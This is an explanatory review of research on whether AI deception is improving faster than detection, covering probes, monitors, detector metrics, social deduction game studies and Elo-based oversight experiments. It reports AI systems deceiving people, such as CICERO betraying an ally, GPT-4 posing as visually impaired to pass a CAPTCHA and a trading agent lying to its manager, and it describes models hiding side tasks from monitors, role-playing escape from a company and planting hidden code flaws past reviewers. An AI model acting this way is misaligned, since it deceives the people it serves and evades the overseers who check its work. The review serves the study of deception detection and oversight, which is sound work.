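# Is AI Deception Improving Faster Than Our Ability to Detect It?

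## What is being compared, and in what units

AI deception occurs when an AI system creates false beliefs in people or other AI systems. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) collects early cases. One involves CICERO, a program Meta built to play the alliance game Diplomacy. Meta intended CICERO to be honest, but while playing France it promised to defend England after agreeing with Germany to attack it. The survey also covers language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In one case, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with a vision disability so that a human would solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle for it.

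Researchers are also working on ways to detect deception. Some train small classifiers on a model's internal activity, some use one language model to check another's work, and human reviewers still judge part of the output. To measure whether deception is improving faster than detection, researchers must first make several choices about definitions and units, and they have made them differently.

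### What counts as deception

Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) briefly summarizes the dispute and notes that the old definition, "to cause to believe what is false", also covers honest mistakes. Some philosophers therefore add that the deceiver must create the belief on purpose and must know or think it is false. Others hold that a person can deceive without thinking that what they say is false, or by leaving something out.

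The dispute is worse for language models because nobody agrees on what would count as a model's intent. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only a regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They leave open whether the system has beliefs or goals. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, set similar conditions for a message from a model to a receiver: the receiver comes to hold a belief at odds with the model's own, acts reasonably on it, and the action brings the model some actual or potential gain. This definition leaves out intent but still refers to the model's belief. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps intent and defines deception by a model as a "deliberate attempt" to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false.

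For measuring trends, an intermediate definition works well enough: a model deceives when it causes a false belief through a statement or act that it has reason to think is misleading. That reason can be a fact in its instructions or one it states correctly when given no motive to lie. A chatbot that invents a court case because it doesn't know the real one has no such reason, and researchers call its error a hallucination. A trading agent that buys on an insider tip and then tells its manager it relied on public news does have such a reason, whatever is happening inside it.

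This definition still covers different kinds of deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) distinguish levels of deception using a scheme from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives birds but cannot stop doing so. An opossum instinctively plays dead when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks, and would play differently against someone else. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice is probably like the opossum, while the AI systems that worry safety researchers most would be like the poker player. These two kinds of deception may look different inside a model, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other.

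Counting misleading outputs can also overstate the problem. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and does not admit it, which looks like deception even though no part of the mechanism aims to mislead anyone. Labelling real lies reliably is hard for much the same reason.

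### Capability and propensity

Suppose a company tells a model to play a spy in 1,000 conversations, and the model fools its partner in 900 of them. The same model then answers 100,000 ordinary customer questions, with no instruction to mislead anyone, and deceives 20 customers. The 90% rate measures its deception capability, which is how well it deceives when it tries or is told to. The 0.02% rate measures its deception propensity, which is how often it deceives in a given setting without being told to.

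Both sorts of figure are reported as measures of "deception", but one can change without the other. Shkolnikov makes this point about Hagendorff's finding that newer language models are substantially better than older ones at deception tasks. The prompts in those tasks give the model a goal it can achieve only by deceiving. Newer models are better at working out how to deceive, but it does not follow that they would choose to do so unasked. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction, treating capability as a precondition of deception that must be combined with an incentive from the model's training and a trigger in its surroundings.

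Smith and colleagues note that most language models default to the persona of a helpful and honest assistant, and that researchers have found it hard to make that persona deceive anyone. Researchers often resort to a fictional scenario that invites deception, but then it is unclear whether the model is deceiving or just playing the part. MASK, a widely used benchmark presented as a measure of propensity, puts models under varying pressure to lie. But propensity depends on the setting, so the rate at which a model lies under MASK's pressure may have little to do with the rate at which it lies at a help desk.

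Detection ability should be compared more directly with models' capability to deceive than with their propensity to, because better lies are harder to catch. Propensity determines how many lies there are to find, which affects how useful a detector is in practice, as the false-alarm calculations will show.

### Three kinds of detector

When a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and returns a score. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, build theirs from DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 examples that each pair a truthful reply with a deceptive one. They run the model over the replies, read off the activations at its middle layer and at the last piece of content in each reply, and fit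 a logistic regression. If h is the list of activations, the score is

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where the fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b so that deceptive replies score near 1 and truthful ones near 0.

A probe may detect a lie that the text alone doesn't reveal, because the lie may still leave a trace in the model's activations. But training a probe requires labelled lies, and the trace may look different in conversations unlike those in the training data. Researchers call this difference between training data and data in use a distribution shift. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models.

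A monitor is a language model that reads what another model produces and scores how suspicious it looks. It may read the model's replies, the actions of an agent (a model that runs commands or uses websites, for instance) and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that many models write before they answer or act. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

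Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well anyone can judge a model's behaviour from its actions, outputs and written reasoning. It is a property of the model being monitored, so it falls if the model's reasoning text becomes less informative, even when every monitor is as good as before.

A human judge usually has only the conversation, though a person can also check a claim. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) cites research in psychology and criminology in which people detect deception poorly but do better with certain tools, such as asking a suspect to recall events in reverse order. That research concerns people lying to other people. A chatbot has no face to watch, and telling a story backwards may be no harder for it than telling it forwards, so the findings apply loosely at best.

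Companies combine these detectors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, investigating agents, and finally human responders. A weakness in one layer therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole system weak.

### Scoring a detector

A detector that returns a score needs a threshold above which it flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more honest cases. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge a detector by itself, since a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their thresholds to reach true positive rates between 60% and 99%, and reported the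 false positive rate at each.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

A high AUROC can make a detector seem more useful than it is. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the detector's operator accepts false alarms on no more than 1% of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 then catches only half of the deceptive replies, while one with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83%. A chart of AUROC against model size can therefore look almost flat near the top even when the share of deceptive replies caught changes a lot.

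The share of a detector's alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are deceptive. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 replies are deceptive, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 950 of the deceptive replies and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Under 9% of its 10,940 alarms are correct. The table varies one number at a time.

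| Deceptive replies per million | True positive rate | False positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |

Catching more of the lies barely helps the reviewer who has to read the alarms, but reducing false positives helps a great deal. The case with 10,000 lies shows why trends are hard to interpret. The detector is the same as at the start, but the model lies ten times as often. As a result, a much larger share of the alarms are correct, while the number of missed lies rises from 50 to 500.

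### Three meanings of "generation"

Measuring a trend across model generations requires putting the models in order. The tidiest order is by size within one family. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested five of Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and six Qwen-3 models, from 600 million to 32 billion. Earlier, Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, scored a probe on models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and got 0.981, 0.989, 0.993 and 0.995, where 1 is perfect. Models in one family share much of their training recipe, so differences between their results are easier to attribute to size. But models aren't always released in order of size. Meta released its 405-billion-parameter Llama in July 2024 and the 1-billion one two months later, so sorting the same results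 by date would give a different curve.

Most people who say "generation" are thinking of release date, and compare this year's best models with last year's. Release order is also the order that matters for policy. But a company changes many things between releases, including the model's size, its training data and the way it reasons, so we can't tell from a trend by release date which of these changes caused it.

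Researchers can also rank models by their score on a general capability index, which combines many tests into one number. Cooney, Africa and Irving did this in *Did you lie?* (2026) for 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They prompted the models to lie and tested four detectors. All four tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by capability and by detector performance gives the same order.

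These orderings can give different trends. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* compares a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer to reach the same capability. The smaller model was easier to monitor, though it used more computing power overall. Charting these two models by size shows monitorability falling as models grow, while charting them by capability puts them at the same point on the axis, with different monitorability. For detectors, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that larger models were generally better at spotting lies, but some did worse than smaller ones, so comparing only two sizes could suggest the wrong trend.

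### A shared unit, and a detector that stays put or doesn't

Suppose that from one generation to the next, a model's win rate as the liar in a party game rises from 40% to 60%, while a probe's AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Which side improved more depends on whether we measure success or failure. Measured by success, deception improved more, because the win rate grew by half and the AUROC by less than 6%. Measured by failure, detection improved more, because the liar's losses fell by a third, from 60% to 40%, while the probe's shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1 fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05. Knowing more about the models wouldn't settle the question, because the two figures measure different things on different scales. It is meaningless to say that one side is outpacing the other until both are on the same scale.

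Measuring both on a common scale requires testing deceivers against detectors. One workable measure is the share of lies that get past a detector at a fixed false positive rate. Another is Elo ratings, the skill scores that chess players use. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) illustrates the need for such measures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had models attempt a hidden side task within another task while other models monitored them. Models with longer time horizons, meaning that they can complete tasks that take people longer, were better at both hiding the side task and monitoring. Plotting either skill alone would show improvement, but not whether the gap between them was growing or shrinking.

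Even with a shared unit, the answer can depend on whether researchers use a frozen detector, which stays the same as models improve, or an updated one, which is rebuilt for each generation of models with the best tools of the time. Suppose a monitor built in 2024 catches 90% of the lies told by that year's models, 75% of those told by 2025's models and 55% of those told by 2026's, while a monitor rebuilt each year catches 90%, 91% and 92%. The frozen monitor's results show that the models have become better at lying, and a researcher who wants to isolate that progress needs this series. A developer deciding whether to trust today's safeguards needs the updated series, which shows that detection has kept up.

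Researchers often cannot freeze a probe and use it to compare models. The activations of a small model and a large one differ in length and meaning, so a probe fitted to the first will not run on the second. Researchers can still use the same recipe to fit a probe at each size. If a single model is trained further after its probe is fitted, they can either keep the probe or refit it. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave their models further training and kept scoring the replies with the original probe, which ran on the original model's activations. When they refitted the probe to the newly trained models instead, the rate of undetected deception stayed the same within the usual variation between runs.

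Updating detection methods takes effort, and we can't assume that anyone will make it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of safety testing, includes the possibility that tests become less sensitive once AI systems use skills such as deception during the tests, unless evaluators make a targeted effort to find more robust methods. Computing time also affects detection. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor watching a strong agent does better when it has more computing time to reason. If a new monitor gets ten times as much computing time as the old one, part of its advantage comes from that extra time.

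### The two claims in circulation

One claim is that detection can keep pace. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe during training to decide whether each reply went to an expensive, reliable reviewer or a cheap one that lies can fool. With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies in the 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter one. Undetected lies can still be this common because the set-up rewards a lie that gets past the probe more than it rewards the truth, so training favours those lies. They caution that false positive rates can climb to impractical levels when the probe's training data differ from the data it is used on.

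The opposite claim is that detection is falling behind. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of unreleased frontier models, many properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale. It bases this on two proxies for monitorability, which OpenAI calls imperfect: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how far it can control what it writes. Chen and colleagues go further and describe an arms race in which every countermeasure pushes models towards subtler deception. Curvo (2025) made the claim earlier and more tentatively in *The Traitors*, suggesting that deception skills "may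 scale faster than detection abilities" based on a game in which a few language models misled a larger group that was trying to unmask them.

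## Social deduction games, where the claim was first made

Curvo's suggestion came from a social deduction game, a kind of party game in which a few players have a secret role and everyone else tries to identify them. Dimitry Davidoff created the best-known one, Mafia, in 1986. Werewolf has almost the same rules with different characters. Among Us is set on a spaceship, where crewmates do chores while impostors try to kill them without being seen.

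A round of Mafia has a night and a day. At night the mafia, who know each other, choose someone to kill. By day the survivors, including the mafia, discuss who did it and vote to expel one player. The town wins by expelling all the mafia, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players.

These games suit deception research because researchers know from the start who has a reason to lie, and the vote shows whether the lie worked. Liars and lie-catchers also play in the same match, so researchers can measure both skills on one scale. But each match gives only one result. If the killer escapes in 70% of games, the innocent players fail in those same games, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether the killer was good or the voters were bad. To find out, researchers have to keep one side fixed and change the other. A single rating per model, as on the Werewolf leaderboard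 in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, can't separate the two skills.

### Hoodwinked

O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, did vary the two sides separately. Four players search a locked house for a key, and one of them is assigned to kill the others. After each murder, the survivors each make one statement and then vote on whom to banish. O'Gara used four OpenAI models, in ascending order of academic test scores: GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One model played the killer and one played all the innocent players, with 50 or 100 games for every combination. The table gives the share of games in which the innocent players banished the killer.

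| Innocent players | Ada as killer | Curie as killer | GPT-3.5 as killer | GPT-4 as killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

O'Gara compared killers who faced the same innocent players. In 18 of the 24 possible comparisons, the innocents banished the more advanced killer less often. On average, they banished the more advanced killer in 36% of games and the less advanced one in 51%. However, the less advanced GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on most measures. The advantage of advanced killers seems to have come from talking, because they murdered in front of a witness about as often as the others, but players who had seen nothing were less likely to vote against them in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

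The same table also has evidence about detection, which O'Gara did not count. Each column has the same killer but different innocent players. In 20 of the 24 comparisons within a column, the more advanced innocents banished the killer more often. Averaged over all opponents, the banishment rate falls by 22 percentage points when GPT-4 replaces Ada as the killer and rises by 23 when GPT-4 replaces Ada as the innocents. So in the earliest of these experiments, deception and detection improved by about the same amount.

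Some of the innocents' improvement probably has little to do with spotting lies. When Curie played a witness who had just seen the murder, it voted for the killer only 82% of the time even without any discussion, because it was losing track of the game. GPT-3.5 always voted for the killer in that situation. Nearly all the change on both sides also happens between the GPT-3 models and GPT-3.5, so the table shows a single jump more than a steady trend.

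Discussion worked against the killer overall, even though the killer could speak too. In games among copies of Curie, it lowered the witnesses' accuracy from 82% to 70%, but it raised the killer's banishment rate from 33% to 55% because witnesses could tell the others what they had seen.

### The Traitors

Curvo's game, from May 2025, has ten agents, three of them traitors. The traitors secretly agree on a victim each night, and all the survivors talk and vote each day. Curvo ran ten games each with GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-V3. On average, 93% of GPT-4o's traitors survived to the end, compared with 33% for each of the other two models. When GPT-4o played the loyal agents, only 10% of their votes went to a traitor, compared with about 55% for the other models. Curvo concluded that GPT-4o was better at deceiving but also easier to deceive, and the suggestion about scaling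 is based on that contrast.

The 10% figure for GPT-4o's faithful agents is far below chance. Nine agents remain at the first vote, so a faithful agent who picked one of the other eight at random would choose a traitor 37.5% of the time. Something therefore steered the faithful agents' votes away from the traitors. The traitors may have been persuasive, or the faithful agents may have gone along with any accusation they heard.

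Coordination may also have played a part. The traitors always voted as a bloc, whichever model was used. Agreement among the faithful was lowest for GPT-4o, at 58%, compared with 83% for DeepSeek-V3. If six faithful agents scatter their votes, three traitors who vote together can expel anyone they choose without deceiving anybody.

There is also very little data. When nobody catches a traitor, the night killings and wrong expulsions reduce the seven faithful to three after two votes, and the game ends. At a 93% survival rate, about 28 of GPT-4o's 30 traitors survived, so most of its games must have ended this way. The result is therefore based on little more than twenty group votes. Curvo describes the runs as proof-of-concept demonstrations and the findings as preliminary.

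Three models would be weak evidence of a trend even with thousands of games. Two of them scored almost the same, and the third was clearly different. Their release order doesn't support the claim either, because the oldest model, GPT-4o (May 2024), had a larger gap between lying and catching lies than GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) or DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024).

### When a model plays against itself

The most serious problem is that every game of The Traitors used copies of a single model. Suppose a traitor's chance of surviving depends on its skill at lying, D, minus the faithful's skill at catching lies, C. Games among copies measure only D − C. If DeepSeek-V3 has a D of 5 and a C of 5, its difference is 0. If GPT-4o's difference is 3, it might have a D of 8 and a C of 5, which would make it a much better liar than DeepSeek-V3. It might equally have a D of 5 and a C of 2, which would make it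 no better at lying and worse at catching lies. Curvo's two findings, that traitors often survived and that the faithful voted poorly, are largely the same finding.

A steady rise in D − C over many generations would still be worth knowing about, because it would mean that models were getting worse at catching copies of themselves. But it wouldn't show which skill had changed, and it could mislead anyone who took it for a measure of detection in general. In O'Gara's table, for example, the banishment rate in games among copies falls from 56% for Curie to 43% for GPT-3.5 and 26% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 innocents did badly mainly against GPT-4 killers. They caught Curie's killers in 72% of games, more often than Curie's own innocents did.

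Having different models play each other solves this. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) does so in a small version of Mafia, scoring each skill separately across many pairings. Two large Among Us studies also mixed models, but their results conflict on which skill is improving.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 text-based games with 18 models, randomly assigning the roles of five crewmates and two impostors in each game. They rated each model's skill separately as an impostor and as a crewmate. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, were much better impostors than the other models, but smaller and older models were about as good as them at playing crewmates. Newer models had higher ratings for deception but showed no such improvement at detection. This is much stronger evidence for the claim than Curvo's.

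However, both ratings come from wins and losses, and an impostor can win without deceiving anyone in conversation, by killing efficiently or staying alive until the game runs out of time. The design may also hide improvements in detection. There are five crewmates and two impostors, so one skilled crewmate has less influence on the result than one skilled impostor, and crewmate ratings will tend to bunch together.

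Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to measure deception directly, using 8,718 games with 21 models. In some games, all the players were copies of one model, but most games mixed different models. Before and after each discussion, the crewmates stated how likely they thought each player was to be an impostor. A successful deceiver should be under less suspicion after the discussion than before. In the games among copies, suspicion of the impostors rose on average for all 21 models. In the mixed games, an impostor's win rate correlated only weakly (0.22) with its ability to lower suspicion, and more strongly (0.47) with a score for staying alive and making progress. Among the models with public weights, larger ones were better at detection but no better at deception, the reverse of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found.

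That conclusion also needs some caution because the measure probably understates how much the lies helped. Suspicion can rise in a meeting because of what a witness reports, and it might have risen further if the impostor had kept quiet. The gain in detection was also small. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of the crewmates' probabilities, so a crewmate who put 50% on everyone would score 0.75. The smallest public models averaged 0.80 and the largest 0.83. In six-player games with two impostors, the average over all models was 0.749, no better than putting 50% on everyone.

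The two studies' results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Newer models could win more often as impostors by moving and killing more cleverly, without becoming more convincing when they speak.

### Scoring single statements

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scores each statement for deception, a finer measure than wins or votes, which cover a whole conversation. In 100 games of Werewolf with eight players, two of them werewolves, the speaker privately recorded after each statement whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged the same statement. The paper takes from *The Traitors* the hypothesis that deception scales faster than detection, and reports that models lie often but detect lies only moderately well.

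Players flagged 48% of the statements that speakers themselves called deceptive. About 72% of the flagged statements were deceptive by that measure, compared with 69% of all statements. A player who flagged every statement would therefore have been right almost as often. The AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The labels are doubtful as well. Ordinary villagers, who have no reason to mislead anyone, marked 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive, nearly the same proportion as the werewolves' 56 of 74. Many of the villagers' "deceptions" were hedges or omissions. Other figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 7,320 statements and a deception rate of 31% for werewolves, while the results section gives 324 statements and a rate that works out at 76%. Agarwal and colleagues don't name the models that played or compare one model with another, so WOLF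 doesn't test the hypothesis, though it offers a method for doing so.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examines the kinds of deception players used in 1,100 games of Among Us, with Llama 3.2 playing every role. Google's Gemini classified what the players said in meetings. Of the statements it classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." Only 2.2% were outright false. Players equivocated more in games with more expulsions, but none of the types of deception predicted who won.

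A detector that checks claims against the facts would catch very little of such talk. But vague talk that doesn't help an impostor win isn't evidence of powerful deception. The study used copies of one model for every player, so it can't show whether stronger models equivocate more or do it more effectively.

### A comparison with human players

None of these results shows how models compare with people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 played by people recruited online for earlier research. Kao and colleagues removed the roles from the transcripts and asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two mafia. It named at least one correctly in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones, where random guessing would have given 38% and 40%. The paper concluded that the models deceive better than people do.

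The difference is too small to support that. The percentages come from 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones, but these are not all separate games, because the detector read each game several times, up to the end of successive days. Even if they were all independent, the standard error of the difference would be about seven percentage points, larger than the difference itself. The order also reversed on the fourth day, when the detector did better on the models (78% against 62.5%), though only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

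The two sets of transcripts are also very different, with model games running to roughly 30,000 words and human games to about 430. The deceiving models may have been hard to spot because the innocent ones also wrote long, cautious analyses of everyone's behaviour. The study includes a human baseline but tests only one deceiving model and one detector, so it can't show a gap opening over time. It also doesn't measure how well people catch lies told by models, because the model games had no human players.

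### What the games leave out

In every game so far, the rules told some players to deceive, so the results measure how well models can deceive, not how likely they are to do it. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game that leaves that decision to the model, the rate of deceptive behaviour ranged from 6% to 100% depending on the model. Losing at Werewolf also has no consequences outside the game, and models' training data probably includes a great deal about how to play it, so a good bluff may be a competent performance of a familiar role.

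Having a secret role isn't the same as lying, either, since werewolves often tell the truth and villagers make mistakes. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 150 Chinese Werewolf games among 12 models and asked five other models to tell wolves from villagers from a single utterance. The judges were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the researchers also found that a simple text classifier could separate ordinary villagers from villagers with special powers with 90% accuracy, although both are on the honest side. A detector trained on games can therefore score well just by learning how each role usually talks.

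Most of these games consist entirely of text, which limits the forms deception can take. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a version of Among Us inside Minecraft, where agents can also mislead through what they do and where they go. It also notes that models are hard to compare because a player's memory and planning software affects how well it plays, so a result may reflect that software as much as the model.

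The players trying to identify liars in these games know that a liar is present, and in The Traitors three of the ten players are liars, whereas a monitor at a company may have to find one deceptive reply among thousands of honest ones. The monitor's job is easier in other respects. Even in games where the impostors write out their plans in private before they speak, these players see only public events and conversation, while a developer's monitor could read the plans.

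## Skill ratings for deceivers and detectors on one scale

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) matched 14 models against each other in four games, including a version of Mafia, and measured how fast skill at lying and skill at catching lies rise with a model's general ability. They were studying scalable oversight, the idea that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. Because they measured both skills on the same scale, their results also bear on whether deception is improving faster than detection.

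### Two ratings for every model

The paper calls the deceiver, which tries to escape oversight, the Houdini, and the detector, which tries to stop it, the Guard. Each of the 14 models plays both roles against every model, including itself, which makes 196 pairings. The results form a table in which each row is a detector, each column is a deceiver, and each cell is the share of games the detector won.

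Engels and colleagues summarize this table with Elo ratings. Each model gets two of them, E_G for playing the detector and E_H for playing the deceiver. The detector's predicted chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A detector should win 50% of games against a deceiver with the same rating, 64% if it is rated 100 points higher, 76% if 200 points higher, and 91% if 400 points higher. Every additional 400 points multiplies the detector's odds of winning by ten.

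The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Suppose detector A beats deceiver X in 76% of games and deceiver Y in 50%, while detector B beats X in 50%. Then A is 200 points above X and level with Y, and B is level with X. B is therefore 200 points below Y and should beat Y in only 24% of games. If B actually wins 40% of them, no set of ratings matches all four results, so the fitted ratings match them only approximately.

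That compromise can hide a weakness against one particular opponent, such as the trouble GPT-4 innocents had with GPT-4 killers in O'Gara's games.

Ratings are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding 50 points to every rating in the table would change none of the predictions. We can interpret the difference between a detector's rating and a deceiver's, and how steeply each kind of rating rises from weak models to strong ones.

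### From general ability to skill at a game

For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. They then fitted a line with up to three parts to each set of game ratings. If g is a model's general rating, its game rating E is

- E₁, a constant, when g is at or below a threshold g₁
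- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and a second threshold g₂
- E₂, a higher constant, when g is at or above g₂.

On the lower plateau, models are too weak to play properly, so small gains in ability don't help them. On the upper plateau, they already play as well as anyone can. In between, the slope α is the number of game points a model gains for each additional point of general ability. If α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 general points gains 50 game points.

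Engels and colleagues first tried the fit on a counting game with no deception. Two players count up from 1, saying one to four consecutive numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by ending each turn on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. They asked models to write programs that play the game, and all three parts of the curve appeared. Weak models often broke the rules, stronger ones improved steadily, and the strongest had found the winning strategy and could not improve further.

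A plateau can mislead anyone looking for a trend, because detectors that stop improving at an easy game may simply have mastered it. In the four oversight games, Engels and colleagues included a plateau only where it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

The height of the lines matters as well as their slope. If a game is hard for deceivers, they can lose most of their matches while improving faster than the detectors. For example, if the detector's line starts 200 points above the deceiver's but the deceiver's slope is greater by 0.5, the lines cross after 400 general points, and the deceiver has the advantage from then on.

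### The slopes, game by game

| Game | Detector's rating as general ability rises | Deceiver's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the deceiver's | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Hidden code flaws | Rises slightly | Rises, more steeply than the detector's |

Detection improved faster than deception in three of the four games. But what the deceiver has to do varies widely between games, and only some of it is lying.

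The Mafia result seems to contradict Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who found in Among Us that newer models were better at deceiving but no better at detecting. Part of the explanation may be how the two studies formed teams. In each Mafia game, one mafia member faced five villagers who were all copies of one model, so replacing that model with a stronger one improved five players, while a stronger deceiver improved only one. In Among Us, a strong crewmate could be teamed with weak ones. The detector's slope therefore depends partly on the rules of the game.

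In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model reads the arguments and decides who is right. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognize it once an opponent points it out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had tested debate with judges weaker than the debaters. Engels and colleagues followed them in withholding the source text from the judge. Stronger judges chose the right answer more often, but the debaters' strength made little difference.

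Engels and colleagues call this promising, because it suggests that a good judge can hold up against very persuasive debaters. But they count both debaters as Houdinis, even though one argues for the truth. A stronger debating model strengthens the honest case as well as the dishonest one, and the two improvements may cancel out, so the flat line doesn't show that stronger models are no better at defending a falsehood. The results also varied across the four collections of questions, with only 20 questions drawn from each. Judges improved on three collections, but on the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, both lines were mostly flat.

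In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays the monitor trying to contain it. Each submits five actions per month to a narrator, which writes the story and decides after five months whether the AI escaped. The narrator was always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger monitors won more often, but stronger escapers did not. Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because all the models proposed similar kinds of plans.

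The narrator's habits probably influenced the results too. A scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, usually the person the AI is trying to manipulate, appears in about 12% of the stories. A model wins this game by writing plans that make a convincing escape story, and Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

The fourth game is the only one in which the deceiver's slope was steeper. One model alters a working program so that it contains a hidden flaw, and another reviews the program and decides whether something is wrong with it. The deceiver also loses if the altered program fails its ordinary tests or the flaw has no effect. Weak models often lost this way, whatever the reviewer decided. Stronger models were better at writing working code, but when their flaws did work, those flaws were no more likely to get past a given reviewer than those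 from weaker models.

Suppose a weak model produces a working flaw in 30% of its attempts and a strong one in 60%, and the reviewer misses half of the working flaws from either. The weak model wins 15% of its games and the strong one 30%, so the strong model rates about 154 points higher even though it is no better at concealment. A model whose every attempt worked would still win only half its games against that reviewer, so beyond that point its rating could rise only if it got better at hiding flaws.

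The code game also doesn't penalize a reviewer for false positives, so one that called every program suspicious would never lose.

### One set of slopes, two headlines

Suppose a deceiver and a detector start with equal ratings in some game. For each additional point of general ability, deceivers gain 0.6 rating points and detectors gain 0.9. If general ability then rises by 400 points, the newest deceiver is rated 240 points above the starting level and the newest detector 360 points above it.

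| Deceiver | Detector | Detector's rating minus deceiver's | Detector wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0 | 50% |
| New | Old (frozen) | −240 | 20% |
| New | New (updated) | +120 | 67% |
| Old | New | +360 | 89% |

The same skill ratings can show detectors doing worse or better over time, depending on which matches are compared. In a table of matches like the one Engels and colleagues compiled, a row shows one detector facing stronger and stronger deceivers, and its success rate could fall from 50% to 20%. The diagonal shows matches in which both players improve together, and there the detectors' success rate could rise from 50% to 67%.

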